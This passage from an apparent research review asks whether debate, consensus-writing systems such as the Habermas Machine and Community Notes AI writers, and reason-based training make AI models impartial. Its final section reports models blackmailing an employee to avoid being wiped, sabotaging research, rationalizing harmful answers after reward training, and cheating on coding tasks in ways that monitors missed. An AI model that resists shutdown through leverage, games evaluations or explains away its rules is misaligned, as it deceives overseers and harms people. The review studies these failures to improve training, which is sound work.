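Debate helped people significantly, although they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Consultancy made no significant difference to them. Among the AI judges without instructions, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while the small Gemma model became much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, but that could be due to chance.

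In other trials, the researchers told AI judges to begin with a true or false general belief. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate moved it slightly further toward its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. This resembles motivated reasoning, but the model may have been following the instruction to hold that belief. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate is most useful when it supplies facts a judge lacks, and the stronger models probably knew many of these facts already.

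Human judges have exploitable weaknesses as well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports 196 written explanations from debates in which one debater used a biased argument. Judges sided with that debater 62% of the time. They tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, though the samples were small. A dispute over whether a grant exists offers much more of that sort of evidence than a dispute over how much a Saturday session matters.

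### Juries that share a mistake

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue that a diverse jury might protect a debate from one judge's systematic errors. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

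Copies of one AI model are close to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated within a jury, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Juries of Qwen3 models scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on one test, and juries of MiniMax models between 0.66 and 0.71. A standard formula for correlated measurements says that n judges with correlation ρ are worth about

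n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth about 1.05. Mixing families of models did not make the errors independent either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the whole panel, because the majority vote diluted its verdicts with weaker ones that largely repeated each other.

Carro and colleagues had more success with people. When they combined verdicts from groups of people and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate afterward did not improve accuracy further. With AI judges, increasing the panel from three to seven did not reliably improve accuracy, and making three copies of the same model reach a consensus reduced it from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view,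 and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion did help panels of seven judges based on different models and given different personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

A jury can correct mistakes only if its members make different ones. If they disagree because their interests differ, the vote mainly reflects which interests are most common. A jury of parents, pensioners and a few dialysis patients might fully understand the plan that favors the majority and still vote for it. Adding jurors in the same proportions would make that verdict more certain but no fairer.

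### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments score the judge or the generator against a right answer, so they measure accuracy. Accuracy matters for impartiality because a lie can hide who loses from a plan. But the majority plan contains no lie, and the director can still prefer it after an opponent points out how it would affect the dialysis patients.

Li and colleagues' protocol shows the limit fairly clearly, because both debaters must first accept a rule for how the answers to small questions determine the answer to the large one. In the case of the cheaper machine, they might agree to go by the majority of studies. In the case of the budget, they could establish exactly how much each patient gains under each plan and still disagree about whether to choose the plan with the highest total or the one that is best for whoever gains least. Breaking the question into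 smaller factual ones won't resolve that dispute, because it is about the rule itself. Kenton and colleagues likewise warn that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to distinguish sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk.

Some studies have tested debate on contested subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues used judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views. According to Carro and colleagues, debate outperformed consultancy in that study. However, the study also scored judges on accuracy, so the disputes were about facts. It didn't test how debate works when people accept the same facts but want different things.

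An earlier study by Carro and many of the same colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), comes closer because it used subjective questions. The researchers estimated which side each model favored, then let it choose a side to defend before an AI judge with an assigned persona. Models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they had favored, even though they argued their own side more persuasively. People in Tetlock's experiments behaved similarly when they knew their listener's views.

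The researchers call their measure of the models' beliefs relatively weak, and they did not train the models on the verdicts. With such training, a model that chose its own position and often argued before parents could easily earn reward by defending the Saturday session. Assigning sides prevents this but gives the model no practice in deciding which side deserves to win. Developers also have to decide which interests get a debater. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* compares debate with American criminal trials, in which the prosecution's greater resources distort outcomes. Giving both sides the same model removes that imbalance but does not help patients whom neither side represents.

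A debater can also pursue its own aim while remaining honest. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true statements can lead to the same correct verdict. The debater can choose among them to influence what else the judge learns, and the effect can grow over many rounds. At the clinic, a debater might prove that the budget won't cover both services while talking only about the cost of dialysis. Everything it said would be true, but the director might start to see the dialysis patients as the problem.

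The effect of debate training on a model's own values is unclear. Schwardmann's human debaters came to believe the side they had been given. A model that argues both sides of every question may not drift toward either, but it does learn to defend wrong answers when that works. Kenton and colleagues' generator, which chose its own answers, became more accurate, the most encouraging result so far. But as the critic, the same model learned to attack solutions it had previously been willing to confirm. The courtroom models went on to invent evidence in other persuasion tasks, so the critic's habits might spread too. Kenton and colleagues leave to future work whether debate training makes a model less deceptive or sycophantic elsewhere.

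## Models trained for approval across disagreeing groups

A model in a debate only has to convince the judge, but some other systems have to write a single text that people on opposite sides will accept. These systems are about as close as experiments have come to making a model justify itself to everyone. Google DeepMind has built some for small political discussions. On the social media platform X, AI models now write fact-checking notes that appear publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful.

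### From opinions to a group statement

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups in the United Kingdom questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Each person typed a short opinion. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, then drafted statements for the group, and everyone gave each draft two ratings from 1 to 7, one for its quality and one for how much they agreed with it. Training and testing involved 3,211 people.

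The researchers trained the writing model to imitate drafts that people had rated highly for quality, whatever position those drafts took. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which uses a person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with a draft. For a new question, the writing model produces 16 drafts, the reward model scores each draft for every group member, and a social welfare function combines each draft's scores into one. The group sees the draft with the highest combined score. Predicted approval therefore mainly affects which finished draft is chosen and has little effect on the model that writes the drafts.

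The function is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)),

where uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how strongly the rule favors whoever agrees least. When α is 0, W is the average. As α approaches 1, W becomes the nth root of all the scores multiplied together, and as α grows without limit, W becomes the lowest score. The table applies all three rules to two invented drafts.

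| Members' agreement | Average (α = 0) | Product rule (α = 1) | Lowest score (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 2 | 5.20 | 4.82 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5 |

As with the clinic's plans, the rules disagree: only the average favors the draft that one member dislikes.

With real groups, the choice of rule made no reliable difference. Drafts chosen for the highest average agreement did not get higher averages than the others, and drafts chosen to satisfy the most reluctant member did not satisfy that person better. In the only comparison that chance could not easily explain, the average rule did more for the most reluctant member than the rule designed to help them. Bakker and colleagues suggest that drafts with a high average already tend to please dissenters. Both the average and the lowest agreement in the group were higher with drafts chosen by the average rule than with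 drafts from untrained versions of the model.

The rules might matter more for a budget. A writer can often win over a dissenter by adding a sentence that the others don't mind, whereas money for one group of patients has to come from another. About half the questions in the main test also had no dissenter, and a rule can only select from the drafts it is given. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) addresses the reliance on existing drafts with methods that steer the wording toward the least satisfied member. But it measures satisfaction by the probability a language model assigns to the statement given each person's opinion, and real people might react differently.

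### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this system into the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 British adults. The new version predicts how each member would rank 16 drafts and combines the predicted rankings through a simulated election. Members then rank several of the winning statements themselves and write criticisms of the group's top choice. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members vote again.

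Rankings stop people from gaining influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but they also hide real differences in how much is at stake. A person whose life depends on the outcome gets the same vote as someone with a mild preference, so equal votes don't guarantee that similar interests get equal weight.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (about 126 words, versus 105 for the mediators'), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were amateurs, and neither side could revise its statement after criticism, so the result is weak evidence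 of how the system would compare with a professional.

A separate set of 155 raters, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. (The article's one-page summary does list perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, but the detailed results don't support that.)

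The criticisms helped. In three experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked a statement more simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers also compared revisions that used the criticisms with new statements written without the criticisms. Members still preferred the revisions.

People's own views also converged. The share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% before the discussions to 38.6% afterward in one experiment, with similar changes in two others. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. But the effect may not depend on AI, because views also seemed to converge when groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's.

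### What happened to minority views

Tessler and colleagues used another language model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "no" to "yes" on the question, so they could estimate how far each side had pulled the group's statement toward its own position. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. It seems that the first statement leaned toward the majority, the minority objected, and the revision moved somewhat toward the minority's position.

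This is good evidence that the system doesn't simply write for the largest faction. But the measure covers only where a statement falls between yes and no, and a statement can fall in the right place while leaving out the reason that mattered most to someone. Opinions also shifted toward the majority more often (in 29% to 32% of discussions) than toward the minority (20% to 26%).

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. It met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine issues, including immigration, climate change and Brexit. Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. There was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of the issues. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers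 found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused these shifts. The assembly had no expert testimony, which normally precedes such discussions, and the system doesn't check facts, so it can write a clear statement of a group's false belief without correcting it.

### Agreement through omission

A statement can also win wide support by leaving out whatever people disagree about. Outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than the mediators', which is evidence against this, at least in groups of five. But a randomly chosen example that Bakker and colleagues print, about speed limits, suggests this can happen. One participant wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths, another wanted some limits in built-up areas reduced and better enforced, and the third thought the limits were mainly fine. The system's statement said that current limits were appropriate,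 called for stricter enforcement near schools, and suggested teaching drivers about fuel use and pollution. It did not propose lowering any limits, though two of the three participants had asked for at least some reductions.

The statement isn't vague, and each participant could find something of their own in it. But it supports leaving things as they are and offers an education campaign to the participant who cared most about pollution. Habermas would probably call this a compromise. One example can't show how common this is, but it shows that a text can reflect everyone's opinion without giving much weight to what some of them wanted.

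The problem may get worse in larger groups. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that optimizing for the endorsement of a large, varied population might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. This would make each step easier to check. But if one person at each table raises the same concern and every table's statement omits it, the concern won't reach the later stages, even though 100 people shared it.

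Tests of large-scale summaries suggest this danger is real. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarize 1,000 opinions at a time, and asked the people who wrote the opinions whether theirs was a minority view. Every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. Those models weren't seeking each member's approval, so the Habermas Machine's election might do better, but only if some of its drafts mention the minority's concern.

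### People left off the panel

For some statements, Bakker and colleagues secretly withheld one or two members' opinions from the model and then asked the whole group to rate the result. The members left out agreed with the statement less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, though they rated its quality about the same. This shows that the system was responding to the particular people in the group and not just writing statements that anybody would like. It also means that the statements represent people less well when they aren't consulted.

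Being absent may well harm people more in practice than it did in the experiment. The researchers withheld opinions without regard to their content, so the people left out presumably held much the same range of views as those who remained, and other members may have made their points for them. But future residents, or patients too ill to attend, may have needs that nobody on the panel shares.

The system can serve some panel members poorly because it relies on predictions of what each member will accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that these predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't usually write in standard English. People over 65 were also underrepresented in the data used to train the system. One remedy they propose is to show members the predictions and let them make corrections. They also acknowledge that a public decision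 can burden people who aren't on the panel, and that members might misstate their opinions to get the result they want.

### Endorsing a text and exchanging reasons

Several scholars argue that the Habermas Machine shouldn't be named after Habermas. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that group members write and vote alone, and never have to answer one another's arguments. The system predicts their preferences instead of having them defend those preferences to each other. He also thinks the designers misread Habermas on agreement. In Habermas's theory, people who argue must be open to reaching agreement, but a good discussion can end without it. The Habermas Machine always returns a winning statement, so it can't conclude that the two sides are irreconcilable.

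Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a related objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argues that people who sit alone and send text to a machine are not deliberating, because deliberation includes the friction through which people come to trust and respect opponents. He notes that the 2024 study did not measure how members' attitudes toward each other changed, so the machine may have found wording they could agree on without resolving any of the underlying conflict. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises similar doubts about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

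Tessler, Evans and colleagues come closest to replying in their 2026 paper. They explain that "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another would count, and could set the agenda for a later meeting or vote. They also argue that writing in private protects people from social pressure, and report that group members often said they had learned about other viewpoints. They concede that trust and empathy may suffer, and say nobody yet knows how much this affects whether people accept the outcome.

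This is a reasonable defense of the system as a tool for starting discussions, but the critics' point is stronger on whether approval training encourages impartial reasoning. The reward model predicts how much someone with a given opinion will approve of a statement. It doesn't assess whether the statement answers that person's argument, or whether the argument was good. The criticism stage is closest to what Habermas had in mind, because members can object and the text has to change to keep their support, but they can object only once and never hear a reply.

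Later projects have moved further from face-to-face argument. *Habermolt* (2026) uses AI representatives to deliberate for people, because reading and writing still limit how many can take part. People may not welcome this. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 1,850 people surveyed in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

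Community Notes lets volunteers on X attach short, sourced corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each proposed note, and the platform shows it to everyone only if it wins support from people who have tended to disagree. Such rules are called bridging algorithms. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simple version that ranks each text by its approval rate in the group that likes it least, which is the lowest-group rule again. X's method infers each person's viewpoint from their past ratings, so nobody has to define the groups in advance.

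A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm models the rating that person u gives note n as

r = m + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here m is a baseline shared by all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and fₙ is the note's slant. In practice, negative values of fᵤ correspond roughly to the political left and positive values to the right (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). The last term accounts for raters liking notes that share their slant. Support that slant can't explain goes into iₙ, the note's helpfulness score, and the platform shows the note if iₙ is above a threshold.

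Suppose 90 left-leaning raters (fᵤ = −1) and 10 right-leaning raters (fᵤ = +1) judge two notes. The baseline is 0.3, everyone is equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and the threshold is 0.4.

| Note | Left's average rating | Right's average rating | Average of all ratings | Slant (fₙ) | Helpfulness (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Bridging | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

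The partisan note has the higher average, but its helpfulness score is only 0.20. This follows from 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the right. The platform would show only the bridging note, and adding more left-leaning raters with the same opinions would not change that. (The real algorithm also pulls scores toward zero, which holds back notes with few ratings.)

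The rule therefore protects a political minority from being outvoted, but not a minority spread evenly across left and right, such as people with a rare disease. The clinic's dialysis patients were unprotected for the same reason when developers grouped the listeners by neighborhood.

The rule can also suppress true statements. *Community Notes* (2025) observes that bridging favors subjects people can agree on and may neglect contentious claims that can be verified as true or false. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), many valid notes never appear because the opposing sides don't agree on them, and an organized group can bury a note by voting it down. Waiting for agreement also delays notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites findings that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened.

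### AI writers that aim for agreement

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed also using the bridging score as a training reward, under the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A program would simulate how raters with different viewpoints would judge a draft, calculate the draft's expected helpfulness score, and reward the model accordingly. The paper warned that a model trained only to maximize the score would quickly settle on a "safe, bland optimum", and suggested also rewarding notes that try new styles or lines of research.

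X now runs a system built on similar predictions. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on Community Notes, describe a writer that tries to predict acceptance at nearly every step:

1. A filter estimates whether a post is likely to end up with an accepted note and discards many that aren't.
2. A version of the Grok language model researches the post and writes up to three drafts. Its training used information about what people had previously found helpful.
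3. A classifier picks the draft that best addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.
4. Further models reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't accept, and check screenshots of the sources.
5. After posting, another model watches the ratings from each side and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The writer does well on its target measure. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of those X displayed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

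It also discards many posts and draft notes. From the largest stream of posts, it drafted notes for about 77,000, submitted notes on about 9,000, and had a note accepted on 946. That stream contained 73.4% of the posts on which people had written an accepted note, but only 55.8% were left after the first filter. Some of the missing posts probably had too few readers to collect enough ratings. Still, a model can succeed by avoiding posts where acceptance looks unlikely, without getting better at resolving the hardest disputes, which it leaves to human volunteers.

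Li and Bakker built a different AI writer from prompts, search tools and quality filters, and tested it on X. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it posted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all found a higher share of the AI notes helpful. On the scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for differences among notes and raters, the AI's advantage was about 0.10 in the center and on the left but only 0.01 on the right. The advantage was also smaller among raters with more extreme views.

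The platform accepted 13% of these AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. That gap may be misleading, because the AI could write only about posts that users had already flagged, and its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18). Raters tended to describe them as more neutral and better sourced. The AI did particularly well on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are often available.

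Both studies measured what raters thought of the notes, not whether the notes were accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it came out before X allowed AI to write notes in September 2025. Raters with opposing politics can catch falsehoods the other side favors, but they probably won't catch a mistake both sides share.

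### Whether the habit carries over

Bakker and colleagues tested their system on subjects that were not in its training data. People preferred its statements to those of the untrained models about as often as they had on familiar subjects. But the task was still to write a statement for a group based on that group's opinions. Neither they nor Tessler and colleagues report asking the trained model to make a moral judgment or divide resources on its own, with no one's approval to predict. The researchers who studied AI-written notes also looked only at notes.

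The fairness of the DeepMind systems may not carry over, because much of the balancing happens in the simulated election, outside the model that writes the drafts. If developers changed the election to count only homeowners' votes, the same model would still write the drafts, but the statements would start to favor homeowners. The version of Grok that writes notes for X is more likely to have changed in a lasting way, because its own training used the raters' judgments. Researchers could test this by comparing it with the ordinary Grok model on decisions that no rater will see.

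## Models trained on reasons and models that learn to rationalize

Some models behaved better after researchers trained them to explain why an action was right. Other models were rewarded for breaking their rules, and they learned to give reasons why the rules did not apply.

### Teaching Claude to explain itself

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes did seriously wrong things in fictional tests. In one test, each model handled a company's email and learned that an employee who was about to wipe the model was having an affair, and some models blackmailed him.

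*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this misconduct out of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic first generated scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI could reach its goal by acting unethically, and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that did not do so. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

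They then generated new responses using extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to admit uncertainty about what to do. They removed the instructions before training. The AI still behaved well in every response, but it discussed the ethics of the choice more often instead of just passing over the unethical option. Training on these responses cut misconduct to about 3%.

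The most efficient training data contained no such scenarios, only conversations in which a *user* could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Training data added | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical deliberation | about 30 million | about 3% |
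| Good actions with ethical deliberation | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior, which suggests it had learned something more general than how to pass these tests.

The benefit of training on advice depended largely on the last step of preparing the data. In that step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants it to behave, and rewrote the response to fit. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, not much lower than with no added training.

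The models' explanations changed too. A model that chose blackmail might call it "an ethical gray area" and then go ahead because being wiped would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal. After the advice training, the model considered five options, rejected blackmail as an invasion of privacy and a bad precedent for AI systems, and accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had the authority to order it.

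This is encouraging evidence that practice at justification can change what a model does. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that a user sees, and they had switched off the models' private thinking. Yet the training also changed what the model did when it was acting on its own rather than advising a user. Singer hoped reasoning would change people in this way.

However, the drop from 15% to 3% doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the instructions behind the best responses also described the AI as deeply opposed to deception and willing to leave final decisions to humans. Those responses may therefore have expressed different commitments as well as included more explanation.

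The developers, not an audience, chose these examples, with Claude's help, by checking them against a document that Anthropic had written. When they selected examples of good actions using the model that scores responses in Anthropic's training from human feedback, the results were even worse than 15%. They think this model's scores were a poor guide to what was appropriate in such situations. If so, training a model to earn high scores would have done little to teach it the explanations that worked.

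The tests also concern deception, harm and human oversight, so a model could pass all of them and still favor the pensioners when dividing the clinic's budget.

### Explaining the values behind rules

Examples of good behavior usually fit more than one principle. If developers train a model on clinic plans that all keep the dialysis machine, it might learn to compare patients' needs, or it might learn that expensive machines are important.

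Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, try to control which principle a model learns. They add a stage between pretraining on a huge amount of general text and the later training on examples. In this stage, the model learns from invented documents that discuss the requirements in its model spec (another name for a constitution) and the reasons for them.

To demonstrate this, they trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and it went on to prefer affordable art, transportation and fashion. The other had been trained on documents that attributed them to loyalty to America, and it took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

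The method also worked on tests like the blackmail scenario. With the documents and the examples together, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on examples alone, even with written reasoning included, left it at 48% and 14%. (With a great many more examples, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents.)

Li and colleagues then compared three specs containing the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another divided them into many detailed subrules, and the third explained the values behind them at about the same length. The table shows how often the models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify a harmful action.

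| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations of values | 2% | 0% |

Length cannot explain why the value explanations worked better, since the subrules were just as long. A more likely explanation is that a model can read an unexplained rule in any way its wording allows, while a stated purpose excludes readings that would defeat it. For example, a model might take "Protect patients with serious needs" to permit closing the dialysis unit if it decided that a long drive to another hospital was merely inconvenient. That reading is harder to defend when the spec states that the rule's purpose is to keep people alive.

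It is less clear how long such lessons last. Kutasov and colleagues trained some models on documents about Claude's constitution, and the benefits survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results with a different set of documents. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored much the same in realistic tests as models trained on documents about badly behaved AI. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up to Li and colleagues' work that used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reports better results for the later stage, training on conversations, which instilled the intended traits robustly, even in unfamiliar situations.

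A model can also learn what a constitution says about Claude without applying it to itself. After the document training, Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

### When the reward opposes the rules

The models in these studies learned good reasons and had no incentive to ignore them. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) examined what happens when a reward has already taught a model to break its rules.

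The researchers trained five versions of Llama 3 8B, another small model. They rewarded one for complying with harmful requests. They rewarded each of the other four for always recommending a different type of choice, which was either the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff or the delayed one. They gave the models no rules during training. Afterward, they added a constitution calling for the opposite behavior to the prompt and told the model to reason about it before answering.

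The longer the models had been trained, the less they followed the constitution and the more strained their reasoning became. One argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society because it would anger people and so raise awareness. A model that had learned to prefer immediate payoffs was told to seek the greatest long-term benefit, and reasoned that it might not even need the larger payoff in a year. Models trained either to take risks or to be cautious argued their way around a constitution that favored the opposite.

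The prompt may have contributed, because in the four versions about choosing an option, it asked the model to state what it thought was the right answer before working through the constitution's principles. In Tetlock's experiments, people who had already committed to a position also put their effort into defending it. The models complied more when the prompt simply demanded strict compliance, but in most settings their compliance still fell as training went on. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

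The excuses sometimes misled models that were checking the answers. Howe and Carroll had an untrained copy of the same small model check whether each answer followed the constitution. It correctly flagged some answers as violations when it saw them without the reasoning, but approved them after reading it. This became more common as training went on. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 answers.

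Something similar could happen at the clinic. Patients who see only the majority plan may notice that it leaves out the dialysis machine, while patients who also read a fluent explanation may decide that the omission is reasonable. Rewarding acceptance would then reinforce the explanation along with the plan.

### Character training and its excuses

Howe and Carroll's models first saw their rules after training, so a constitution that a model had learned thoroughly might have held up better. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They used character training, which taught the model a constitution through documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. Its five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The last two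 made it easy to check whether the model had learned the constitution, because the original model had neither preference.

They then rewarded the model for breaking the rule against harm. Each harmful request appeared both in plain form and rewritten as a math problem. They rewarded helpful answers to the math version and penalized answers to the plain one. They tested the model on new harmful requests, also rewritten as math problems.

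The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, but they caught up by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution on other prompts, their rate of harmful answers still rose to 65%. The rule against harm may have had little to do with their slower initial rise, because the rate for a model whose constitution lacked that rule rose about as slowly.

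The models differed more in their reasoning. The character-trained models argued that their rules did not cover the request before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same harmful training. One character-trained model reasoned that a shiv, a homemade knife, was "just a small weapon". Another allowed a request about using stolen credit cards because the crime was not lethal. The original model often treated the request as an ordinary math problem and gave no justification.

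The 92% suggests that the models kept consulting their rules, but that the reward changed the conclusion they reached. Forgetting the constitution probably does not explain the drop in refusals, because reminding the models of it, either in their instructions or at the start of their reasoning, did not bring refusals close to the earlier level. Nor does the 92% mean that character training made the models more harmful, since models with and without it ended up answering about as many harmful requests.

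Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat despite their rule against gaming evaluations. On one of two sets of test tasks, AI monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. They seem to have cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. Khursheed and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Colognese and Ward (2026), in which models that learned to cheat despite an anti-cheating character showed more motivated reasoning and more often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

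Some effects of the character training persisted. On short writing tasks that stated how the answer would be scored, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful", the character-trained models still gamed the scoring about half as often as the original model. Training on harmful requests made the original model lie more in a separate test, but barely affected the character-trained models. Rewarding one kind of misconduct therefore does not necessarily undo everything a model has learned about good conduct.

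The experiment was deliberately artificial. Half of the prompts in the harmful training were in the math form, and ordinary training rarely rewards a forbidden act so consistently. But a reward for getting listeners to accept a plan could be just as consistent if most listeners preferred an unfair one.

### Do stated reasons help?

Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reasons given for the rules. One constitution gave none, another said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from America's interests. After the harmful training, the models made excuses about equally often with all three constitutions. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that explaining values nearly eliminated self-serving readings of rules.

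The later reward probably accounts for much of the difference. Li and colleagues tested how models interpret their rules in a new situation, where an explanation can point to the intended reading, while Khursheed and colleagues tested whether models would keep following their rules after being rewarded thousands of times for breaking them. The outcome is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards that encourage it.

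This can't be the whole explanation, because Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between the constitutions even before the harmful training. The one small sign in favor of reasons came from tests like the blackmail scenario, where the models without value-based reasons behaved somewhat worse than the original model, while the one with American reasons behaved about the same. But each constitution went through character training only once, so that difference could be chance. Li and colleagues repeated their comparison four times, with larger models that had more misconduct to correct.

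The content of the reasons may also matter. The American constitution says that the model should avoid causing harm because America can't lead unless the world trusts its AI, and because Americans are most exposed to the harm. By this reasoning, a stabbing matters if it damages America's reputation or the victim is American. The study therefore doesn't test an impartial reason, such as the idea that the person who gets hurt counts as much as the person asking for help.

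An impartial reason might hold up better because it allows fewer exceptions. If harm is wrong only when it makes people trust America less, a model could excuse a harmful answer that nobody would trace to its source. That excuse doesn't work if the reason is equal concern for the victim.

But most of the printed excuses were about whether the request was harmful, not about the reason for the rule. Examples were that the weapon was small or that the user only wanted an analysis. A model could make such excuses while accepting that everyone counts equally. At the clinic, it could agree that the dialysis patients' lives matter as much as anyone's and still reason that the next town's hospital must have a spare machine. Better values would not correct that claim, because it is a factual one that has to be checked with the hospital.

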